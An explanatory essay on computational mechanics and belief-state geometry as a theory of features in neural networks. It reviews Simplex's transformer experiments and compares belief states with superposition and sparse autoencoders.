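# Computational mechanics as a theory of features in neural networks

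## What does a predictor have to remember?

Computational mechanics is a branch of physics that studies how much of the past an observer has to remember, and in what form, to predict the future as well as possible. James Crutchfield and his colleagues have developed it since the late 1980s, mostly to describe chaotic and noisy physical systems. Simplex, a research organisation that the physicist Paul Riechers and the neuroscientist Adam Shai founded in 2024, argues that researchers can use the same theory to work out what to look for inside a neural network.

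Researchers usually call the units of information that a network represents internally "features", but they haven't agreed on what counts as one. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) point out that this makes features hard to study in a principled way, since researchers lack cases where they know the true features in advance. Two teams can find different features in the same network and have no standard for deciding between them. Simplex (2025) wants a definition "on the network's own terms" that does not depend on what humans expect to find.

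A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The long lists of numbers it produces along the way are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which the layers read from and add to. In one small transformer that Shai and colleagues trained, this vector was 64 numbers long.

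A network's activations are numbers without labels. To test whether they carry some known quantity, a researcher fits a linear probe. The researcher collects the activations *a* for many inputs, along with the true value *b* of the quantity for each input, and uses ordinary regression to find weights *W* and an offset *c* such that *Wa* + *c* is close to *b*. If the fit holds up on inputs not used in the regression, the activations contain the quantity in a simple form, though the network may not use it. The researcher has to choose the quantity before fitting the probe, and Simplex takes its candidates from computational mechanics.

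### Grouping pasts by their futures

*The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (Crutchfield, 2017) traces the theory to research on turbulence. In 1980 and 1981, physicists proposed ways to reconstruct the geometry of a chaotic system from a series of measurements, such as the velocity of a fluid at a single point. By 1987 they could also estimate a system's equations of motion from data, but only if they chose a mathematical form that suited the system. A failed attempt gave them no guidance toward a better form. Crutchfield wanted a method that didn't require researchers to make that choice.

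*Inferring Statistical Complexity* (1989), by Crutchfield and Karl Young, offered a way to decide what a predictor has to remember. It was the first article on computational mechanics, according to the reading list for the *Computational Mechanics Lectures*. Crutchfield summarizes the idea as "Do not distinguish histories that lead to the same predictions of the future."

More precisely, two pasts are equivalent when they give the same probabilities for futures of every length. Each class of equivalent pasts is a causal state. We can imagine building these classes in stages. We first group all pasts that give the same probabilities for the next token. We then split any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two tokens, then the next three, and so on without end. The groups that remain in the limit are the causal states.

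If two pasts belong to the same causal state, adding the same token to both gives longer pasts that also share a causal state. Otherwise, some future would have had different probabilities after the two original pasts. So the current causal state and the next token determine the next causal state. The epsilon-machine consists of the causal states and the probabilities of moving between them on each token.

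This construction looked optimal from the start, but a full proof took another decade. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, showed that knowing the causal state allows forecasts as good as knowing the entire past, and that no other grouping of pasts achieves this with less memory. They measured memory by the entropy of the states, the average number of bits needed to record which state the process is in. For the causal states, this entropy is called the process's statistical complexity. A grouping that predicts perfectly cannot put pasts from two causal states into one group, because those pasts lead to different forecasts. It can only split the causal states into smaller groups, which never takes less memory. They also proved that the causal states are unique, in that any grouping that predicts as well with as little memory has the same states under other labels,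 apart from pasts that have probability zero.

For these theorems, Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that the process is stationary (its statistics do not change over time), that it produces discrete symbols in discrete steps, and that the observer knows the exact probabilities. A trained network learns from a finite sample with finite memory, so the theorems describe an ideal predictor but do not establish how close any network comes to it.

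### Updating a belief

Causal states are sets of pasts, and it is awkward to fit a probe to a set. A second description of the same problem uses numbers. Suppose that a hidden Markov model produces the tokens by moving between unseen states and emitting a visible token at each step. An observer who knows the model but sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state, given the tokens so far. This list of probabilities is called the belief state.

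When a new token *x* arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief *b* into a new belief *b′*:

*b′* = *b* T(*x*) / (*b* T(*x*) **1**)

Here *b* is a row of probabilities, one per hidden state, and T(*x*) is a square table, one for each possible token *x*. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the process, if it is in state *i*, emits *x* and moves to state *j*. Multiplying *b* by T(*x*) gives, for each state, the probability of seeing *x* and ending up there. Multiplying the result by **1**, a column of ones, adds up these probabilities, and the total is the probability that the observer gave to *x* before seeing it. Dividing by this total makes the new belief sum to one. For a stationary process, the sensible starting belief is the long-run share of time that the process spends in each state.

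Starting there and applying the update for every possible sequence of tokens produces the mixed-state presentation, a map of all the beliefs an observer could reach and of how each token leads from one belief to another.

The Zero-One-Random process, from Shai and colleagues, is a small example that illustrates all of this. It cycles through three hidden states in a fixed order. Zero emits a 0, One emits a 1, and Random emits a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. A stretch of output might read 011010011. The nonzero entries of T(0) are 1 for the move from Zero to One and 1/2 for the move from Random to Zero. Those of T(1) are 1 for the move from One to Random and 1/2 for the move from Random to Zero.

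An observer who knows nothing about the current state holds the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), in the order Zero, One, Random. If the first token is 0, *b* T(0) is (1/6, 1/3, 0). The 1/6 is the probability that the process was in Random, emitted a 0 and moved to Zero. The 1/3 is the probability that it was in Zero and moved to One. Dividing by their sum, 1/2, gives the new belief (1/3, 2/3, 0). If the next token is 1, the process must have been in One, because Zero never emits a 1. It must now be in Random, so the belief becomes (0, 0, 1).

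Working through every sequence in this way turns up seven belief states.

| Shortest sequence that leads there | Belief (Zero, One, Random) | Chance that the next token is 0 | Belief after a 0 | Belief after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | (1/3, 0, 2/3) |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1/3 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 2/3 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
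| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 11 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | cannot happen |
| 00 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | cannot happen | (0, 0, 1) |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

An observer can locate the process in its cycle after two tokens, unless they are 1 and then 0. That happens a third of the time, and one more token then resolves the ambiguity. From then on, the observer's belief cycles through the three certain states, which are the causal states of the process. Since the process spends equal time in each, its statistical complexity is the base-2 logarithm of 3, or about 1.58 bits. The four uncertain beliefs are transient, meaning that the observer never returns to them after becoming certain.

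### Why the next token brings in the whole future

In three rows of the table, the next token is 0 with probability 1/2. An observer who only had to predict that token could treat these three beliefs as one. But they give different probabilities that the token after it is 0. The probability is 1/2 from the starting belief, 1/4 from (1/2, 1/2, 0), and 1 from (0, 0, 1).

A language model has reason to preserve such differences even though training scores it only on the next token, because the later token will soon be the next one. Suppose an observer merges the three beliefs into a single memory, "the next token is a coin flip", and then sees a 0. The correct probability of another 0 is now 1/3, 0 or 1, depending on which belief the observer should have held, but the merged memory does not record which one that was.

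Shalizi and Shalizi state the general result in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* and credit it to the 2001 paper. If a summary of the past holds everything relevant to the next token, and the observer can compute the new summary from the old one and the new token alone, then the summary holds everything relevant to the entire future. Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2002) give a proof in *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* that works one token at a time. The observer forecasts the next token from the summary, updates the summary for each token that might come, and repeats this as far ahead as needed.

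The theorem depends heavily on the condition about updating. The merged "coin flip" memory is enough to predict the next token at that moment, but not to update correctly afterwards. A recurrent network satisfies the condition by design, because it carries a single internal state forward from token to token. A transformer does not have to, because it can look back at all the earlier tokens in its window. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious" and treat the theorem as grounds for a hypothesis to test.

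### Why predicting can be harder than generating

In the Zero-One-Random process, some tokens rule out some hidden states, which is how the observer becomes certain of the current state. Mess3, the process behind Simplex's best-known experiment, also has three hidden states, and it emits the tokens A, B and C. But every hidden state can emit every token, so each token only shifts the odds. The observer never becomes certain, and it can arrive at infinitely many different beliefs.

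A belief over three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, called the probability simplex. The corners stand for certainty, and the distance from a point to each side gives the probability of the state at the opposite corner. The seven beliefs of Zero-One-Random are the three corners, the centre and three points along the sides. For Mess3, each token's update maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it. With three possible tokens, there are three copies after one update, nine after two and twenty-seven after three. Repeating these updates without end produces a fractal, which is how Riechers explained the pattern in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, a September 2024 episode of the AXRP podcast.

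A device with three states can generate Mess3, but a device that predicts it perfectly needs infinitely many. The generator is always in a definite state and only has to act from it. The predictor has to infer that state from the evidence, even if it knows exactly how the generator works, and different evidence can call for a different belief. Riechers compared the generator to a mouse and the predictor to a fox. The mouse may follow simple rules, but the fox has to anticipate what this particular mouse will do next, which takes more than being able to behave like a mouse. A system that stores real numbers can still represent any of these beliefs with two coordinates, since each belief is a point in a triangle, but it is limited by the precision of those coordinates.

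Riechers told Filan that the beliefs of an ideal predictor and the moves between them always form a hidden Markov model, whatever produces the tokens, provided the model may have infinitely many states. He called it a common misconception that the theory assumes a hidden Markov model wrote the data, which nobody believes of English. Many different models can generate the same data, so it may be unclear which hidden states the beliefs should range over. Shai and colleagues answer that the process determines a smallest representation, and that this is the one to expect in a network. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) uses generalised hidden Markov models, in which the entries of the vector need not be probabilities. The paper calls this a predictive vector, and two contexts with the same vector still have the same forecast for all future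 tokens.

The epsilon-machine, the central object of the older physics, plays a smaller part in this work. Riechers told Filan that the mixed-state presentation matters more for understanding neural networks, and he attributed the epsilon-machine's prominence to the field's history. Belief updating makes sense even when the statistics of the data drift. As he described it, the epsilon-machine appears only when the data are stationary, as the set of beliefs that an observer keeps returning to. In the Zero-One-Random process, this set contains the three certain beliefs but leaves out the four uncertain ones, which a model has to begin with at the start of a new text.

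## What does Simplex claim, and what do small networks show?

Simplex's most modest claim is that computational mechanics can predict, from the statistics of a network's training data, how the network's activations will be arranged. Simplex states this outright in its July 2025 progress report, which describes a way to predict "what internal structures transformers will learn, and why". The claim is easy to test because researchers can calculate the belief states for a simple data source and check whether they appear in a trained network.

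The same report makes a stronger claim about networks in general, that "networks trained on next-token prediction are trying to represent belief states". Correct predictions about a few small networks would not establish this, because belief states could be one of many things that networks represent, or a by-product of some other computation.

Simplex proposes, but does not assert, the still stronger claim that belief states should replace existing notions of a feature. In the progress report, it calls belief states "at least the beginning of an answer" to the question of what an ideal network would represent, and suggests that they could help researchers redesign sparse autoencoders, a common tool for extracting features. On its 2026 website, Simplex says that its recent work "offers a new foundation for thinking about features". Shai and colleagues were more cautious in 2024, writing that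 one belief state may involve several features, one feature may appear in several belief states, and the exact relationship is an open problem. Riechers told Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, that he wouldn't call computational mechanics the answer to all of interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. He called it "a great foundation" that helps researchers ask better questions.

### A fractal in 64 dimensions

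The founding experiment used Mess3, the three-state process whose belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on its tokens, without showing it the hidden states or the beliefs. They ran every possible input through the trained network, recorded the 64 numbers in the residual stream after the last layer, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the correct belief for each input. A linear probe found a plane in the 64-dimensional space on which the activations formed the predicted fractal.

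With 64 numbers to combine, the probe might be able to produce a fractal from almost any data. To check this, Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs so that each input was paired with the belief for a different input. The targets still formed the same fractal, but the probe could no longer reproduce it and put every point near the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the probe on a random 20% of the inputs, the error was similar on the other 80%. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually as the network's predictions improved.

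These controls show that the network had learned which belief goes with which input, but not that it had learned anything beyond the next-token probabilities. In this version of Mess3, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the state that favours A, and the same formula holds for B and C. The next-token probabilities therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal, and a network that represented only those probabilities would also pass the test.

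A second process separates the two possibilities. Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR) emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. An observer of this process can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. For example, an observer who knows a new cycle is about to start and an observer who has just seen the first bit of a cycle both consider 0 and 1 equally likely, but the second observer also has to remember that bit to predict the third.

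Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the network's representations of every pair of beliefs. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these distances, while distances between next-token probabilities explained only 31%. So the network had kept distinctions that did not matter for predicting the next token but would matter for predicting later ones.

Unlike with Mess3, no single layer contained the whole geometry. It appeared only when the researchers gave the probe the activations of all the layers at once. They argue that the theory allows for this, because the network needs the full belief somewhere, but not necessarily in its last layer. That layer only has to produce the next token and can drop distinctions that don't affect it.

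The theory doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will find a network's beliefs. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Trained networks do represent them linearly, but that is a discovery about training rather than a consequence of the theory.

### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

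In 2024, the theory predicted which geometry to expect but not where in the network to find it. A year later, Shai told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that researchers could start to predict where to look. Such predictions require an account of how a transformer computes beliefs. Bayes' rule updates the belief one token at a time, but attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, works in parallel. At each position, it computes a weighted sum of vectors from that position and earlier ones. In the first layer, each of these vectors depends only on its own token and position, not on the preceding tokens.

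Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what beliefs would look like under this restriction. They start from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states, π, and let each token add its own correction:

constrained belief = π + the sum, over all tokens seen, of [Pr(current state | that token alone) − π]

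The term in brackets is how far the belief would move if the observer had seen only that token and knew how long ago it came.

In one version of Mess3 that they used, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.7 at each step, and the token matches the new state with probability 0.6. A single A raises the belief in A's state from 0.33 to 0.60, a correction of 0.27. One step later, this correction has shrunk to 0.15 because the state may have changed. After two As, the constrained belief is 0.75, while the correct belief, given by Bayes' rule, is 0.73. After a long run of As, the constrained belief approaches 0.93 and the correct belief 0.82. The constrained belief is too high because it adds the corrections separately, even though each new A provides partly the same information as the earlier ones.

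The formula makes detailed predictions about the inside of a one-layer transformer. Each correction shrinks by a factor of 0.55 per step, so attention weights should fall at that rate with distance, whatever the tokens are. The vectors that attention adds up should point toward the three corners of the triangle. Just after attention, the activations should form the fractal of constrained beliefs. The fractal of correct beliefs, which looks different, should appear only after the MLP, a small network that processes each position separately.

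Piotrowski and colleagues trained transformers on many versions of Mess3 and found close matches to all of these predictions. They displayed the fractals using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. Unlike a linear probe, this method does not use the predicted beliefs, although they sometimes rotated the result slightly to align it with the theory.

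They could also predict when a network would fail. Suppose the process stays in the same state less than a third of the time. An A one step ago is then evidence against A's state now, while an A two steps ago is weak evidence for it, so the corrections alternate in sign. A single attention head can't produce this alternating pattern because attention weights can't be negative, but two heads with opposite vectors can. In these cases, transformers with one head learned an incomplete geometry and made worse predictions, while those with two heads learned the geometry the formula predicts.

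Some details did not fit the theory. Before attention acted on them, the vectors for tokens at the first two positions pointed opposite to the predicted direction, and Piotrowski and colleagues say they don't yet know why. The fractal just after attention matched the formula closely when the probability that a token matches the hidden state was between 0.2 and 0.6, but gradually less well outside that range. The researchers also have not worked out how the MLP turns the constrained fractal into the correct one. Still, this is a harder test than the original experiment, because the theory had to predict attention weights, vectors and two geometries in the same network.

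### Beliefs without mutually exclusive states

Beliefs about a hidden Markov model lie in a probability simplex because the model is always in exactly one of its hidden states. But a network's activations are real numbers that don't have to lie in a simplex. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) tests networks on data that have a more compact description without mutually exclusive states.

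They designed a process called the Bloch Walk, which emits four tokens. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate it, but a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can. A qubit's states of complete certainty correspond to the points on the surface of a ball, and neighbouring points are not mutually exclusive, because they lead to similar predictions. For the Bloch Walk, all the beliefs lie in a flat disc through the middle of the ball, so two coordinates are enough to describe them.

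An observer's belief starts at the centre of the disc. In the version that Riechers and colleagues used, the first token moves it just over a quarter of the way to the edge, in one of four directions depending on the token. Later updates follow the same rule as for a hidden Markov model, except that some entries in the tables T(*x*) are negative and so cannot be probabilities.

Their other new test case, the Moon process, comes from earlier work on quantum theory. Neither a finite hidden Markov model nor a finite quantum system can generate it, but the same update rule works for it with vectors of only three numbers.

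Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on these processes and recovered the compact geometries with linear probes. They compared the angles between beliefs in the networks with the angles in the theory. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the compact geometries scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Ordinary hidden Markov models that approximated the Bloch Walk and the Moon process using only the last three tokens scored between 0.36 and 0.56.

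These networks are physically classical. They store real numbers, and a few real numbers are enough to describe a belief about a qubit. The advantage disappears at scale because the number of coordinates grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

Next-token probabilities would be a stronger baseline for the comparison than a model that uses only the last three tokens, which is bound to miss much of the structure. For the Bloch Walk, the next-token probabilities have the same geometry as the beliefs. Each token's probability is 0.25 plus or minus about 0.07 times one of the two coordinates, so the probabilities determine the position in the disc. The experiment is good evidence that networks don't need mutually exclusive states, but for the Bloch Walk it can't show that they represent more than next-token probabilities.

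It also makes beliefs harder to interpret, as Simplex acknowledges, because a coordinate in the disc, unlike one in the triangle, is not the probability of any hidden state.

### Five hidden processes at once

Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that the simplex for natural language, or even for a board game, would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so any network that represents such beliefs must compress them. In their 2026 paper, Shai and colleagues tested one way a network could do this.

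The researchers ran three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks side by side. At each step, each process emitted a hidden "sub-token", and they assigned a single token to each of the 432 combinations. The transformer received only those tokens, with nothing to indicate that they had parts.

A network could keep one joint belief about all five processes. Each process needs a vector of three numbers, so the joint belief needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 numbers. These can vary in 242 dimensions because of a constraint similar to probabilities having to add up to one. The network could instead keep a separate belief about each process. Each of these varies in two dimensions, for a total of 10. This factored representation loses no information if the processes are independent, because multiplying the separate beliefs gives back the joint one.

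Capturing 95% of the variation in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. A factored representation should take 10 and a joint one 135, since some of the joint representation's 242 dimensions vary very little. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation. But networks with 480 dimensions, enough for either representation, gave similar results. So did a version in which each process's behaviour depended on what the processes before it had emitted.

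The theory also predicts that beliefs about different processes will occupy orthogonal subspaces, meaning that directions in one subspace are at right angles to directions in the others. To test this, the researchers varied the sub-tokens of one process at a time, holding the other four fixed, and counted the dimensions in which the activations moved. The five counts added up to 14, while the movements together spanned 12 dimensions. The two numbers would be equal if the subspaces were orthogonal, so the separation was nearly complete.

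In another experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, which ties the processes together. If a token looks unlikely for one process, it is more likely to be noise, so the observer should trust it less as evidence about the other four. A factored representation cannot record such connections and so predicts less well. Still, networks at every noise level first settled into about 10 dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. They stayed close to that number with 20% noise, but with more noise they gradually expanded into further dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for factoring. Recurrent networks showed this preference less clearly, especially the larger ones.

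The form of the output may explain part of this preference. A transformer gives each token a score, which is the logarithm of the token's probability up to a constant. If the processes are independent, that probability is a product of five sub-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. The scores for all 432 tokens then vary in at most 12 dimensions. Having to produce these scores therefore favors keeping the processes apart, whether or not the network represents beliefs. Shai and colleagues also found the processes already separated in the vectors the network assigns to tokens before the first layer. Those vectors contain no information about earlier tokens, so this part of the separation can't come from updating beliefs.

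### What the probes leave open

A probe may find beliefs in a network that the network doesn't use to make its predictions. A direct test would change the activations to encode a different belief, then check whether the predictions change as Bayes' rule requires. Shai and colleagues say that their 2024 work did not directly test whether the network uses these representations to carry out Bayesian updates. Piotrowski and colleagues came closest. They traced how attention builds the geometry and showed that a network predicts worse when it lacks the heads to build it, but they studied only single-layer networks trained on Mess3.

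It is also unclear how much of the evidence concerns beliefs about the whole future. In the 2026 experiments, as Shai and colleagues point out, the belief about each process corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of its next sub-token, so the experiments can't distinguish factored beliefs from factored next-token predictions, though they can distinguish joint from factored representations. The RRXOR result is still the clearest evidence that a network keeps information it will need only later, but it depends on combining all the layers.

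Another objection is that the experimenters chose the data source, so they knew which hidden states to look for, even though other generators could have produced the same data. Riechers and colleagues reply, as Shai and colleagues did in 2024, that the data alone determine the smallest representation. They add that its geometry is the same for every generator, up to a linear transformation such as a rotation or a stretch.

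This is a good answer to the charge that the geometry is arbitrary, but it only partly settles what the features are. Linear transformations mix coordinates, so the theory fixes the shape of the beliefs without determining which directions within that shape count as separate units. Factoring supplies one unit for each independent part of the data source, but leaves the directions within each part undetermined.

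The reply also assumes that someone can work out the smallest geometry. Nobody can do this for natural text, and Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that testing the theory there would require new methods. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, still calls it an open question whether large language models develop such geometry.

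## How does this differ from superposition and sparse autoencoders?

Most searches for features in large language models assume that networks store them in superposition, an idea that researchers at Anthropic and Harvard set out in 2022. The idea addresses the problem that a network seems to need many more features than its activations have dimensions.

In a space of 1,000 dimensions, at most 1,000 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so. Two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of about 0.03, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Suppose a network gives each of 10,000 features its own random direction and adds up the directions of the active ones. It can then estimate a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If the feature and 20 others are active at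 strength 1, the signal is 1 and the interference from the others is typically about 0.14. If all 10,000 are active, the interference is about 3, which is larger than the signal. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, restate the hypothesis as a sum:

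*x* = *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + *f*₃**v**₃ + …

Here *x* is the activation vector, each *f* is the strength of one feature, usually zero, and each **v** is that feature's direction. The sum has many more terms than *x* has dimensions, and any two directions are nearly orthogonal.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. An early example is Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, who used one to extract features from a one-layer transformer. The SAE turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

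*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *e*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *d*

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of nonzero latents in *z*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *E*, *e*, *D* and *d* are learned, and each column of *D* is the direction of one latent. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises the number of active latents, and λ sets the balance between them. That number is hard to minimise by training, so researchers often penalise the sum of the latents instead, or keep only the largest few.

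### What would an ideal network contain?

In its progress report, Simplex describes the idea behind this design as an imaginary "platonic" network with a neuron for every feature, where the features are orthogonal and few are active at once. The real network has too few neurons for this, so features have to share them. An SAE is an attempt to recover the platonic network's activations.

Simplex keeps the idea of an ideal network but disputes what it contains. Neither term of the SAE's loss depends on what the original network learned to do. Simplex argues that if the network learned to predict tokens, the ideal version would contain belief states, because prediction requires them.

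Belief states are neither orthogonal nor sparse. Beliefs that are certain of different states, such as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), are orthogonal, but (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.35, 0.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.99. This closeness is informative because similar beliefs lead to similar predictions. An observer of Mess3 also never gives any hidden state a probability of zero, so the belief vector is never sparse.

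The two accounts are closer on largely unrelated features. Superposition places these features in nearly orthogonal directions, and Shai and colleagues found beliefs about separate processes in nearly orthogonal subspaces. However, the two schemes save space in different ways. Superposition relies on most features being inactive, and they interfere with each other when too many are active. Factoring lets every belief be active all the time, but it loses any connections between the processes.

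### One triangle, two descriptions

Suppose a network represents beliefs over three hidden states using three perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each state. The possible beliefs then form a triangle, and an SAE could learn one latent for each corner. For the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), these latents would take the values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reconstruction would be exact. The same three latents can describe every other belief in the triangle, and each has a clear meaning, the probability of one state. But representing (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) takes all three latents, so with a penalty of λ per active latent, the total penalty is 3λ.

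If the autoencoder also has a latent pointing at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), that latent can rebuild the belief by itself, for a penalty of λ. For the nearby belief (0.45, 0.35, 0.2), its best reconstruction has a squared error of about 0.005, or roughly 1% of the vector's squared length. The total loss is then λ + 0.005, which is less than the 3λ for three corner latents whenever λ is above about 0.0025. Penalising the sum of the latents also favours the single latent, since the corner latents for (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) add up to 1 and the single latent has a value of only 0.62. A well-chosen offset *d* could make one of the corner latents unnecessary, but two would still be active instead of one.

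With enough latents, the SAE can cover the whole triangle in patches and represent each belief with one active latent and a small error. Engels and colleagues make the same argument about any feature that needs two dimensions. Two latents could span it, but both would have to be active, so the penalty pushes the SAE toward learning many latents instead. The number of patches then depends on the dictionary size and penalty strength, and we can infer little from it about the source of the data.

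A researcher who examined one of these patches would probably find it meaningful. Researchers usually interpret a latent by collecting texts that activate it and looking for what they share, and these texts all leave the observer with about the same belief. But a list of accurate labels for the latents would not reveal that they are neighbouring parts of one triangle or that three hidden states lie behind them. The list would also obscure how beliefs change, because one small update might leave the same latent active while another of the same size crosses a border, switching one latent off and another on.

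### The case for sparse autoencoders

An SAE needs only a model's activations, not a known data source, so researchers have been able to use SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. A linear probe, by contrast, can find only a quantity that someone has already thought of. *Position*, a paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues for the 2026 ICML conference, argues that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts, though they may be poor tools for acting on known ones.

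SAEs can also help find features with more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. If an observer is always certain, only the three corners of the triangle occur, and never together. By this definition they are three ordinary features, and an SAE can give each its own latent. If the observer's beliefs spread through the inside of the triangle, they form a single two-dimensional feature. Simplex's account therefore differs most from the SAE account where a network is often uncertain.

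To find irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents that pointed in similar directions and plotted the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. They then tested whether larger models use such circles to answer questions like "Two days from Monday is". In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, moving the activation to another day's place on the circle affected the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation for that word. Simplex's experiments on small networks did not include such a test.

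Engels and colleagues propose a revised superposition hypothesis, in which activations are sums of many sparse features. Each feature may have several dimensions, and different features occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces. A belief about one part of the data source could be such a feature if that part matters only some of the time. But they found few interpretable multi-dimensional features, and they do not know whether few exist or their method missed others.

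### Is sparsity the right assumption?

Some SAE latents are active on more than 10% of tokens despite the penalty. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, asked whether these "dense" latents are a flaw in SAE training. They took an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of sparser latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again, so the density comes from the language model.

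Many dense latents came in pairs pointing in opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some dense latents tracked the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others tracked the first letter of the next token or how uncertain the model's prediction was. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they warn that these latents may span the right subspace without aligning with the model's own features.

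This is evidence against the assumption that all features are sparse. It fits Simplex's account, in which a belief can be active on every token, but doesn't specifically support that account, because a running count of the words since the last full stop would also be dense. Nobody has compared these latents with calculated beliefs.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained classifiers, then tested them on different datasets and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new data. Classifiers that used only a few SAE latents did not match it, although they should have been less likely to learn accidental patterns. A single latent could not fit even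 the training data, and about 20 latents fitted it but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing this result, other failures and the scarcity of clear successes. They found SAEs useful for noticing accidental formatting differences between their datasets, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports similar results on such tasks with simpler methods.

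How much this reveals about features is debatable. Discussing the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, so the experiment does not test whether SAEs break activations down correctly. Smith and colleagues themselves suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe would be combining several other concepts. Either way, the experiment weakens the practical case for SAEs, but it did not involve belief states and so offers no support for them. The successful probe used a label chosen by humans, an approach Simplex wants to move away from.

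*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, another ICML 2026 paper, tests more directly whether SAEs find the right features. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right units. This result also counts against SAEs without favouring any particular replacement.

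### Are the units directions or shapes?

The triangle example predicts that SAEs will break continuous shapes into pieces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire examined this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). They mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space and varied how many latents an SAE could use at once. At one setting, a small fixed group of latents spanned each shape, like the corner latents of the triangle. With fewer active latents, the shapes broke into pieces, and with more, the SAE spread each shape over many partly redundant latents, which the researchers call dilution.

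Tests of five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B found dilution in shapes for concepts such as temperature, colour and age. Rebuilding a shape took many more latents than it had dimensions, and each latent responded to a limited region that overlapped with others. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives an example from the temperature shape, where a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end and a latent for extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither identifies a temperature scale.

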